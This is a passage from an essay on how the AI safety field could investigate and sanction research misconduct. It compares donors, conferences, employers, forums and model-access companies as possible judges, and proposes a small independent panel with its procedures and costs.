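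Having donors judge misconduct is difficult because safety donors are few and some nonprofits rely heavily on one of them. Coefficient Giving, a large donor to Epoch AI, would have been in an awkward position judging the FrontierMath complaint, because a finding of misconduct would have condemned an organisation it had backed. A smaller grantee might hesitate to publish anything that contradicted its main donor's views on AI if that donor could also find it guilty of misconduct.

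Conferences can act quickly when the evidence is in the paper or the review, as ICML did with hidden prompts and banned AI use. They are less able to investigate a payment the paper doesn't disclose. The National Academies describe the same limits at journals. An editor who writes to a university about a suspicious result may get no answer, and can't stop the author from submitting it to a less careful journal. A journal could refuse all papers from that university until it replied, but this would punish innocent colleagues and work mainly for the most prestigious journals. Three or four leading AI conferences acting together would have more power, because researchers could not easily replace all of them.

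Employers have the best access to evidence because they hold the messages, access logs and contracts, and they already dismiss people for leaks. But an organisation that signed a secret contract can't credibly investigate the employee who kept it secret. Swedish and American universities at least answer to an outside agency. An AI company or nonprofit evaluator would have to agree to outside review, and those that most needed it would have less reason to agree than others.

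Of the candidates, only a forum is likely to have any power over the independent researcher who posted the training trick. Moderators could remove her post within an hour without finding her guilty of anything. But they couldn't retrieve copies people had already saved, and she could post the trick somewhere else.

Forums are also good at raising suspicions, though running one can be risky. In 2012 Paul Brookes, a medical professor at the University of Rochester, anonymously ran a site where people discussed suspicious scientific images. By his account it led to 16 retractions and 47 corrections. He closed it in early 2013 after someone revealed his identity and he faced threats of legal action. A cancer researcher later sued people who had criticised his papers on PubPeer, another such site, saying he had lost a job offer because of their comments. A forum that published verdicts of misconduct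 would invite more such lawsuits.

Companies that give outsiders access to their models have great power over evaluators, who may need special access for their most important tests. These companies are also the least suitable judges of misconduct, because a company could withdraw access from an evaluator who exposed a flaw and say the disclosure was reckless. If losing access is to be a penalty at all, someone other than the company should decide when it applies. The company should also promise not to cut anyone off while a complaint is pending.

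### The least machinery a fair process would need

Sweden's division of labour would suit a field with several weak enforcers. A small panel could decide whether someone had broken the rule, while the funders, conferences and other organisations that had signed up decided what to withhold. The National Academies quote the Ryan Commission's list of what a fair process needs, which includes several ways to report a concern, unbiased overseers and separation between those who investigate and those who judge. For AI safety, a bare version might have these parts:

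1. Grant agreements, submission forms and access contracts state the rule, and people who sign them agree to give the panel relevant records.
2. Anyone can complain to the panel directly or through one of the organisations, and none of them may retaliate against a person who complains in good faith.
3. One person investigates and three others decide. None of the four has worked for, funded or competed with either side in the past three years.
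4. The accused receives a written charge and the evidence, and has time to answer.
5. Different people hear any appeal and can examine the evidence afresh.
6. The panel keeps a file on every complaint, including those it dismisses, and an outside auditor reads a sample each year.
7. The panel publishes how many complaints it received and how each one ended.

The panel couldn't issue subpoenas, so it would have to rely on the agreement to hand over records. If an evaluator refused, the organisations could withhold a grant or a conference place because he had broken that agreement, without finding that he had hidden a payment. He would keep his reputation for honesty, at least formally, and the panel wouldn't have to guess what the contract contained.

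Some complaints would be attempts to silence a rival or a critic. The European *BEYOND Guidelines for Preventing and Addressing Research Misconduct* (Bernabe, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) call for measures to prevent such misuse and, where appropriate, for ways to help researchers return to work after misconduct. The panel could reject weak complaints quickly, with written reasons that the auditor would later check. The organisations could also set an end date for every penalty, so that a researcher who failed to declare a $6,000 payment at 25 didn't still have the finding held against her at 40.

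Even this would cost money. Stern and colleagues cite one American case that cost the institution more than $500,000, including lawyers, consultants and staff time. If an AI safety panel could investigate a simpler case for a fifth of that, ten cases a year would still cost $1 million. The panel might well have fewer cases. *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), the annual report of Denmark's national board, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, lists ten decisions for the whole country's research. But a new body can receive more cases than planned. According to Universitetsläraren's *More found guilty of research misconduct* (2023), Swedish planners expected about 15 reports a year, but Npof received 46 cases in its first year, including 11 that universities had already begun.

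The choice of offences would largely determine whether the panel could find impartial members. Lawyers and accountants from outside AI can read a contract and tell whether a paper disclosed it. But the panel would need people who understand frontier models to judge whether a training method was dangerous, and most of those people work for AI developers, compete with those developers, or belong to the small safety community that would bring the complaints.
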